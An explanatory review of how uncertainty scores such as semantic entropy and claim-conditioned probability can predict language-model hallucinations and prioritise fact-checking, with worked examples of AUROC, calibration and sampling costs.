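# Using a language model's uncertainty to predict hallucinations and decide what to verify

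## Hallucinations, uncertainty scores and how a score is judged

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it piece by piece from patterns in their training text. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement from a model a hallucination. Readers usually cannot spot one by its style, because models write false statements as fluently as true ones. The dependable way to catch hallucinations is verification, in which a person, or a program with access to sources, compares a claim with evidence. Verification is slow because one page can hold dozens of claims, and a reader who looks up every one may save little time by using the model.

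Checking only some of the claims takes less work, but they have to be chosen well. An uncertainty score can guide the choice. It is a number that is higher when the model appears less sure, and confidence is the same scale reversed. Researchers compute the score from information such as the probabilities the model gives to the words it might use, or its answers when asked the same question several times. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended use in a clinic, where a system could flag its uncertain diagnoses for a specialist to review.

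The plan rests on four assumptions:

- False claims tend to get higher uncertainty scores than true ones.
- The scores come at a bearable cost in computing and in access to the model.
- Checking the highest-scoring claims first finds more errors than checking the same number at random.
- People or programs correct the errors that checking turns up.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A score can be higher for errors on average and still be barely better than chance at finding them when there is time to check only a few claims. A reviewer can also check a false claim and approve it.

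### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" came into use in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and its meaning has shifted as researchers applied it to new tasks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user shows a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which source the graders treated as the truth.

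The two most important sources for judging a hallucination are the material given to the model and what the model should have learned in training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this division. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied material or has no support in it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the supplied material can neither confirm nor refute it. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model's training data contain, so the benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in and adds questions about things that do not exist. One of its examples is an invented Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. A model that describes the shop's collection of novels has produced an extrinsic hallucination, because no training text can have supported the description.

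Neither kind of hallucination is the same as a false statement. Suppose a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is true, but Bang and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination. Suppose also that a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers "Tokyo", the answer is false but is not a hallucination in their sense, because it agrees with everything in the training data. A checker with a current encyclopedia would mark it wrong, but uncertainty may not reveal the error, since there is no obvious reason for the model's uncertainty to be high.

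Older papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents something in the document and extrinsic if it adds something the document doesn't contain. One model's summary of an article about a London mayoral election included the year, 2016, which was correct but counted as an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentioned it. Human annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

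Many later studies count any false statement as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the field, found that the definitions in use are often incompatible. The broadest usage covers any statement that is false or that lacks support in the source it should be based on.

The choice of whether to judge single claims or whole answers matters as much as the definition. A claim is one statement that can be marked true or false on its own, and a long answer contains many. Liu and colleagues give the example of an article about a firm whose quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. In a model's summary of the article, the firm exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and its chief executive praised the strong performance. The revenue figure is right, but the other two claims contradict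 the article. If the whole summary received a single verdict, the reader would still have to work out which claims to distrust.

### Where the scores come from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest; sampling draws one at random, favouring the likelier tokens. The new token joins the text and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

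P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. The obvious uncertainty score is one minus this probability, or the negative logarithm of the probability.

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers. Fifty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.08, while three tokens at 0.5 each multiply to 0.125, so a long answer with little doubt at any token can score as less certain than a short one with a lot of doubt at every token. The usual fix is to average the log probabilities over the tokens, which amounts to comparing 0.95 with 0.5. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) survey this and several dozen other scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, and note that some providers return only the text of an answer. Where the probabilities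 are available, using them takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated them.

A harder problem is that token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, while a checker needs to know how likely the model is to give that meaning in any wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If a model divides its probability evenly between the two, each gets about a half. A score based on either number indicates high uncertainty, although the model would give the same price every time.

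Sampling several answers can avoid this problem. The user asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and measures how far they agree. The answers have to be compared by meaning, which requires an entailment model to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers have the same meaning only if each implies the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but the reverse is not true, and a checker would want to know that the model alternates between the two.

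Sampling needs only the model's text output, so it suits models whose providers reveal nothing else. Ten sampled answers take roughly ten times the computing of one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 further judgements by the entailment model. Kang and colleagues report that the extra samples often make the estimate more reliable. Other scores need neither many samples nor the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They come from asking the model how sure it is, or from reading its internal activity with a second, smaller program.

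### Missing knowledge and questions with several good answers

A model can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better training data or access to the right document can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, as when the wording is ambiguous or several answers are equally good, and extra knowledge would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that helps a checker find errors. Kang and colleagues link it directly to hallucination, arguing that a model is more likely to make something up when it must answer a question beyond its knowledge.

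A well-informed model might get a high uncertainty score without being wrong if a question has more than one right answer and the model alternates between them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes examples from a collection of real search questions. One asks for the name for mixing up the letters of a word, which could be "anagram" or "dyslexia" depending on what the person meant. Another asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

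In statistics there is a formula for separating the two kinds. It uses entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the probability sits on one answer and one bit when it divides evenly between two:

total entropy = average entropy within each plausible model + information from disagreement between the models

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the last is the epistemic part. For example, two equally credible versions of a model might be trained on slightly different data. When asked for the capital of Australia, one version always answers Canberra and the other always answers Sydney. Each version's answers have zero entropy, but the pooled answers have one bit, all of it epistemic. When asked about the mixed-up letters, each version answers "anagram" half the time and "dyslexia" half the time. The pooled answers again have one bit of entropy, but all of it is aleatoric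 because the spread exists within each version.

The formula needs several versions of the model, or at least a probability distribution over its internal settings. Most users have only one version, and Liang and colleagues point out that a language model's settings are extremely numerous and often inaccessible. In the imaginary case above, someone with only the Sydney version would see no variation, however many times they sampled it. A real model's answers often do vary when it lacks knowledge, which is why sampling is useful, but the variation alone does not show what caused it.

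In practice, ambiguous questions seem to make uncertainty scores much less useful for predicting errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On unambiguous questions, low scores went with few errors and high scores with many, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was much the same whether the score was low or high. More than half of the questions in the search-question collection are ambiguous, in its creators' judgment, as are about 16% of those in TriviaQA, a standard quiz collection that researchers generally treat as unambiguous. Telling the error predictor which questions were ambiguous improved its results, so the problem can be partly fixed. Without that step, the checker spends some time on claims that are correct despite their high uncertainty scores.

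### Ranking ten claims

Suppose an answer contains ten claims. Someone computes an uncertainty score for each, ranks them from most to least uncertain, and then checks all ten. The claims ranked 1, 3 and 6 turn out to be false.

The most common summary of such a ranking is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three false claims and seven true ones make 21 pairs of one false and one true claim. The false claim at rank 1 ranks above all seven true claims, the one at rank 3 above six, and the one at rank 6 above four. That makes 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

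For comparison, Kang and colleagues tested sixteen detection methods on quiz questions answered by Llama-3 8B, a small open model, and got AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.86. On biographies, which are long answers with many facts, the methods they could apply scored between 0.64 and 0.70. An AUROC of 0.81 is therefore respectable for short answers but optimistic for long ones.

A review budget is the number or share of items that somebody can check, and precision at budget is the share of checked items that are wrong. A checker who has time for three of the ten claims and follows the ranking checks ranks 1, 2 and 3. Two of those claims are wrong, so precision at that budget is 2/3. Since three of the ten claims are wrong, checking three at random would find 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 errors on average.

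| Claims checked | Errors found by ranking | Errors found at random, on average | Errors found with perfect ranking | Precision at budget, by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 30% |

Random order is the natural lower baseline for a ranking, and perfect order is the upper limit. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two baselines to measure how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed. With a budget of three checks, the ranking here finds 1.1 more errors than would be expected by chance. Perfect order would find 2.1 more, so the ranking achieves a little over half of the possible gain. The sixth check finds the last error. Each further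 check then narrows the lead over chance, which reaches zero when all ten answers are checked.

Two rankings can have the same AUROC but different precision at budget. If the false claims move to ranks 1, 4 and 5, the number of correctly ordered pairs is 7 + 5 + 5 = 17, so the AUROC is still 0.81. But checking the top three claims now finds only one error, barely more than the 0.9 expected by chance. This happens because AUROC averages over the whole list, while a checker on a small budget sees only the top of it.

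Rare errors cause a different problem. In the original ranking, the top three places held two-thirds of the false claims and one-seventh of the true ones. If the same proportions held for 1,000 claims of which only 10 were false, the checker would review about 148 claims to find six or seven errors. That precision of about 4.5% is still well above the 1% of random checking, and the AUROC could be unchanged, but about 21 of every 22 checks would find nothing wrong.

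All these figures depend on labels that mark which claims were false. Researchers seldom label thousands of answers by hand. Instead, they match answers against a reference text or ask another language model to judge them, and Kang and colleagues warn that a judge model can introduce its own bias. Errors in the labels make any AUROC calculated from them less reliable.

### Calibration is a different property

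A score can also be judged as a probability, by its calibration. A language model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) illustrates this with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that calibration can be measured only over a set of predictions. A single claim is either true or false, so its outcome can't show that a confidence of 70% was wrong.

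Calibration doesn't guarantee useful ranking. If the model attaches "70%" to each of the ten claims in the earlier example, seven of which are true, it is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy. But its scores don't help in choosing what to check, because all ten claims tie. The AUROC is 0.5 (a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair), and three checks find 0.9 errors on average, the same as random checks. Valdenegro-Toro lists such constant confidence among the ways to cheat at calibration.

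Conversely, a score can rank errors perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates with a two-answer case. Suppose the model in the ten-claim example gives 99% to each true claim and 98% to each false one. Every false claim then ranks as more uncertain than every true one, so the AUROC is 1 and checking the three most uncertain claims finds all three errors. But the probabilities are far too high, averaging 98.7% when only 70% of the claims are true.

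Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to fix. With a set of labelled answers, one can work out that "98%" from this model means "probably false" and relabel the scale. Stretching or squeezing the scale in this way does not change the order of the claims, so it cannot fix a score that put them in the wrong order.

Measurements also show that the better-calibrated score can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. On the 842 questions with both signals, stated confidence looked better calibrated: its average gap from actual accuracy was 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement. But agreement had about twice the resolution, a measure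 of how strongly accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and stated confidence, after conversion to probabilities, mostly stayed close to that overall rate, so it was more like the "70% for everything" model than its calibration suggested. Choosing between the two signals by calibration error alone would have meant picking the worse one for deciding what to check.

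Calibration matters when a reviewer uses the score to decide where to stop checking. If the reviewer will tolerate a 5% risk of error in any unchecked claim, about one in twenty of the claims scored at 5% should be wrong. If the reviewer instead has time to check only thirty claims, the score just needs to rank the thirty most likely to be wrong above the rest.

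## Measuring disagreement between repeated answers with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score that rises when a model's repeated answers to one question disagree in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed it for questions with short answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, 2024), published in *Nature*, then tested it as a hallucination detector.

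### Calculating the score

The calculation starts with several sampled answers, typically five or ten. An entailment model sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It reads each answer together with the question. The word "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies the full sentence. Finally, adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group gives the probability of that meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

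semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Here C is a group, P(C) is its share of the probability, and Σ is the sum over all groups. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. One bit, the unit in the Canberra and Sydney example, is about 0.69 nats.

There are two ways to compute P(C). The full version computes each sampled answer's probability from its token probabilities, sums these within each group, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. The discrete version divides the number of answers in the group by the total number of samples. It works even when a provider returns only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version.

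Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1923. By counting, the three groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The highest possible score for ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which occurs when every answer means something different. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) converts the discrete score to a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1. That gives 0.61 for the bridge, but this is not the probability that the answer is right.

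Suppose that all ten answers give 1932 in different words, such as "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge has been open since 1932". They form one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. If entropy were calculated over exact wordings, they would count as ten different answers with a probability of 0.1 each, and the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. The first set of answers would also score 2.30 if no two had the same wording, so a checker using that score could not distinguish a model that always gives the same year from one that gives three different years.

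The full version corrects for wording in the same way. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, but merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33.

Semantic entropy is a score for the question, not for any particular answer. Kang and colleagues distinguish between these two types of uncertainty score. The bridge question scores 0.90 whether the user sees the answer 1932 or 1923, although only one sample in ten supports 1923. Farquhar and colleagues therefore generated one more answer with very little randomness, as the model's best attempt, and used the entropy of the other ten to predict whether that answer was wrong.

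### The first results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of early open models with up to 30 billion parameters. On quiz questions from TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 3.89 groups when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the groups did nearly as well, at 0.79. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a provided passage. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 there, and the count scored 0.66.

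In their *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the focus to confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process. In their example, a model is repeatedly asked the same question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

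They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in a sentence. Some of the questions come with reference passages, but these were left out because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-3.5 grouped the answers and GPT-4 marked them right or wrong. Both were strong models for this work at the time, but all the models used are now old.

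Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. P(True), which shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether its main answer is true, reached 0.698. A classifier that predicted errors from the model's internal activity reached 0.687, and did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data. Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled errors, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. An adapted version scored each claim separately in biographies written by GPT-4.

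The study measured how well the score predicted errors of every kind, without separating confabulations from other errors, so 0.790 probably understates how well it detects confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations are a main kind of error, because the trained classifier could have detected other kinds as well and still did worse. This inference is not very secure, because the classifier learned from only 400 examples per collection and may have been weak.

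The definition of confabulation leaves out errors the model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. The imaginary model that always answers Sydney, for example, has a semantic entropy of 0 on that question. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because many people answer them wrongly.

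### Mistakes in the grouping

The score depends on the entailment model grouping the answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues compared its groupings with 300 hand-labelled examples and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. If the model separates answers that agree, it raises the score of a correct answer and wastes a check. Merging answers that disagree can hide an error.

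Strict two-way entailment tends to separate compatible answers that differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe asking LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the answers went into two groups and the score flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Longer answers are more likely to be split into separate groups even when they agree on the fact in question. "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" and "The bridge opened in March 1932" agree on the year, but neither implies the other. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that newer models tend to write longer answers and that the number of groups rises with length. If all ten answers to each question end up in separate groups, every question scores 2.30 and the scores can't be used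 to rank the questions.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that standard tools compare answers badly. They collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, like "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". A standard entailment model gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, on a scale where 1 means equivalent. General-purpose text encoders, which represent similar texts as similar lists of numbers, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other was a copy with the key fact changed.

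Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder specifically to group answers. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, used another model to mark them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place two correct answers to a question close together and an incorrect one further away. Grouping answers with this encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of model and question collection that were not used in training. The improvement was very uneven, as AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA but only from 0.637 to 0.666 on one collection of questions about images. The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for the ambiguous questions described earlier.

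A simpler remedy is to ask for short answers. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) grouped short answers by exact match, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Switching to an entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026 on TriviaQA and a collection of search questions. In a sample of 200 pairs merged by the entailment model, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. These results come from one small entailment model, but a checker may not need one when answers are single names, dates or numbers.

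### Using degrees of similarity

Another response to bad grouping is to measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding whether they match. Several newer scores start from a table of similarities between every pair of answers. One version divides the table by the number of answers, finds the eigenvalues of the result, and uses their entropy as the score. These eigenvalues sum to 1 and reflect how far the table breaks up into separate blocks.

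If every answer has a similarity of 1 to the answers in its own group and 0 to all others, this gives the same result as semantic entropy. The bridge answers would have eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so a score of 0.90. The results differ when similarities fall between 0 and 1. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 0.33 nats. Grouping would give a score of 0 if the two answers count as the same and 0.69 if they do not.

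Kernel language entropy, the best known of these scores, adds a step that spreads similarity through a network of related answers. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, it averaged 0.677 or 0.682, depending on the form of that step, while semantic entropy averaged 0.610 with the same kind of entailment model. With the trained encoder, both forms rose to 0.756 and semantic entropy rose to 0.726. Semantic entropy therefore gained more from the encoder's better comparisons than from switching to degrees of similarity, though the two worked best together.

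### How many samples are enough

Ten samples can easily miss some of the meanings a model might produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that the discrete score is therefore too low on average. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If many species are seen only once, there are probably others that haven't been seen at all.

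A standard formula from ecology estimates the share of probability that the sample covers as 1 − f/n, where f is the number of groups with a single member and n is the number of sampled answers. In the bridge example, one group has a single member, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Dividing the three meanings in the sample by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 3.3. A matching correction for entropy raises the score from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats.

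McCabe and colleagues combined this approach with an estimate based on similarities between answers. They tested it on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question collections. In all 20 combinations of model and collection, their corrected score from ten samples came closer than the plain count to the score from 100 samples, which they used as the standard. They also found that an estimate of the number of meanings, with no entropy calculation, ranked wrong answers at least as well as many of the more complicated scores.

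Sampling more answers helps only if the answers can vary. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give nearly the same answer each time even when they are uncertain. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, produces more variety but also more wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 and found that their results depended little on the details of sampling.

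### Reducing the cost

Generating the extra answers takes most of the computation. With ten samples plus the answer the user reads, the model generates eleven answers instead of one. Grouping adds comparisons, but Kuhn and colleagues reduce these by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all ten samples agree, that takes 18 judgements instead of 90. A text encoder needs even less computation because it processes each answer only once. Hoche and colleagues trained one that cut the comparison time from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds per question with 20 samples.

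Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the number of samples. Their method keeps a running estimate of the entropy and of how uncertain that estimate is, and stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough, so it takes more samples for harder questions. It also uses the token probabilities, which are ignored when only counting how many answers share each meaning. If the first answer is "Paris" with a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have a probability of at most 0.05, so the entropy must be low and further samples would add little.

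On average, this method needed 59% as many samples as the standard calculation to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was largest with the fewest samples. For Llama-3.2 on TriviaQA, the new method had an AUROC of 0.768 with two samples, compared with 0.699 for the discrete score. With five samples, the new method had 0.792 and the discrete score had 0.775. The method needs token probabilities and about 200 practice questions, so it does not suit models that return only text. Another option, which needs no extra samples, is to train a small program called a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity.

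### Newer models and answers from a second model

Chejarla's November 2026 study is a useful update because it covers eight fairly recent open models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to GLM 5. Two of them, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, write out reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six collections, which cover mathematics, multiple-choice tests, trivia and web searches.

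The study also tried taking some of the samples from a second model of similar size, made by a different company. A third approach kept the model's ordinary answer and compared it with two others. One came from the same model after a change to the prompt, such as reversing the order of the multiple-choice options or asking for the equations first. The other came from the second model. The score was the number of these two answers that agreed with the ordinary one.

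The table shows how well each score found errors in the answer that the user would receive. Generations include that answer.

| Score | Generations per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 1 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy, 3 samples from the same model | 4 | 0.786 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples from the same model | 6 | 0.814 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples from the same model | 11 | 0.835 |
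| Semantic entropy, 3 samples from two models | 4 | 0.819 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples from two models | 6 | 0.844 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples from two models | 11 | 0.857 |
| Agreement with a changed prompt and a second model | 3 | 0.852 |

Semantic entropy still works on these models, but going from five samples to ten raises its score by only about 0.02. Using a second model works better for the same number of generations. The three-generation check did about as well as ten samples from two models, and the difference is too small to tell from these data which is better. All the scores used stated confidence to break ties, which helped considerably. In a slightly different comparison, removing the tie-breaks lowered the score of ten-sample semantic entropy from 0.829 to 0.784.

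The second model detects wrong answers better because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. When the original answer was wrong, another sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the question collection. The second model gave it 19% to 44% of the time. The second model also disagreed more often with correct answers, which caused some extra false alarms.

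Counting how many checks agree with the original answer also captures information that entropy misses. The original answer was wrong 45% of the time when one of the two checks agreed with it, and 79% of the time when both checks contradicted it and agreed with each other. Both cases have an entropy of 0.64 nats because each splits the three answers into a group of two and a group of one, but a checker should clearly look at the second kind first.

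At the provider's list prices, 1,000 questions cost $0.07 with one answer and a stated confidence, $0.21 with the three-generation check, and $0.71 with ten samples. These amounts are far less than a person's time would cost, but they are for short answers. A reasoning model has to write out its reasoning again for every sample, and Chejarla ran the two gpt-oss models at a low reasoning setting. The study does not show what sampling would cost, or how well it would work, when a model reasons at length.

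The three answers disagreed on about 30% of the questions, and those questions included 84% of all the errors. Checking the same number of questions at random would find about 30% of the errors. About two-thirds of the answers flagged by disagreement were wrong, compared with 24% of answers overall. However, more than half of all the errors came from the web searches, where the models were wrong about 74% of the time. A reviewer who knew that could have found many of the errors by checking those first, without computing any score.

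## Scoring the separate claims in a long answer

Even a short biography makes many claims, and usually only some of them are false. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring such answers. In its tests, GPT-4o's biographies averaged 24 claims in 96 words. About 79% of the claims were right, which leaves roughly five errors per biography. If a checker only had time to verify five claims, a single uncertainty score for the whole text would not help them choose which five.

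Whole-answer scores also do poorly at comparing long answers. Semantic entropy, for example, tends to put each long answer in its own group. Bouchard and colleagues measured how well each score correlated with the share of a biography that was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Semantic entropy's correlation was between 0.31 and 0.47, depending on the model. Scoring the claims separately and averaging the results raised it to between 0.56 and 0.73.

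Scoring whole sentences takes less computation, but a sentence in these biographies contained about five claims. For four of the five models, more than half of the sentences failed a check against Wikipedia. Warnings on whole sentences would therefore flag too much text to save the reader much work.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most researchers use a language model to split the answer into claims. Bouchard and colleagues instructed theirs to write one fact per line, normally in the form "subject + verb + object", with full names instead of pronouns. In one example from their instructions, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of them build on each other: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and he was the pilot for that mission in 1969. If the sentence had named the wrong mission, that one mistake would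 have made two of the eight claims false. Error counts, and any precision at budget calculated from them, therefore depend on how finely the model splits the text.

The splitting seems reliable. Two of the researchers examined 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made sense only in context, and three claims were missing from the lists.

Scores that use token probabilities need a further step, because the split claims are new sentences and the probabilities belong to the original text. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) handles this by showing a GPT model a claim and the sentence it came from, and asking which words in the sentence support the claim. About 5% of the claims in answers from Vicuna 13b, an early open model, got no score because the GPT model declined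 to answer or listed words that were not in the sentence. A word can support several claims, so when the system highlights doubtful text, it leaves a word unmarked if any claim that word supports looks reliable.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in English, French, Spanish and German, splits answers into claims with a simple rule instead of a language model. A new claim starts at each punctuation mark or common function word, such as "was" or "in", and several of these in a row count as one boundary. In the answer "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", a new claim starts at "was", so "was Clovis" alone can be labeled incorrect. The splitter works on the original text, so every claim matches a run of tokens. Splitting takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers, whereas a language model would have to generate all the claims again. But a fragment like "was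 Clovis" means nothing by itself, so a person or an entailment model needs the surrounding words to judge it.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Once the system identifies which words belong to a claim, the obvious score is one minus the product of their probabilities. This score also rises for reasons unrelated to error. After writing "She was born in", a model might continue with a year or a place. Both could be correct, but the probability is split between them, so each looks uncertain. Synonyms also split the probability.

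Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability to remove both effects and keep only the model's doubt about the fact itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. At each word of the claim, take the ten likeliest words the model could have written there.
2. Put each alternative in place of the original word and use an entailment model to compare the two versions. The comparison uses only the words of the claim up to that point.
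3. Keep the alternatives that imply the original version, which count as having the same meaning, and those that contradict it, which count as a different answer to the same question. Drop the neutral ones, which would have begun a different kind of claim.
4. Divide the probability of the alternatives with the same meaning by the probability of all those kept.

As a formula, the score for one word is:

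CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

Suppose the model continues "She was born in" with "1931", and its likeliest words are these:

| Possible next word | Probability | Compared with "She was born in 1931" |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.40 | Same meaning |
| Norway | 0.30 | Neutral |
| Oslo | 0.20 | Neutral |
| 1932 | 0.06 | Contradicts |
| 1930 | 0.04 | Contradicts |

The score excludes the two places, so it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80. The model's probability was split between years and places, but most of the probability on years was on 1931. If "1932" had a probability of 0.35 and "1930" 0.25, with no places among the alternatives, the score would be 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40. The probability of "1931" is 0.40 in both cases, so a score based on it alone would be the same for both.

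The uncertainty of the whole claim is one minus the product of its word scores:

uncertainty(claim) = 1 − CCP(word₁) × CCP(word₂) × …

Function words such as "she" and "in" automatically get a score of 1. If "born" scores 0.95 and "1931" scores 0.80, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24.

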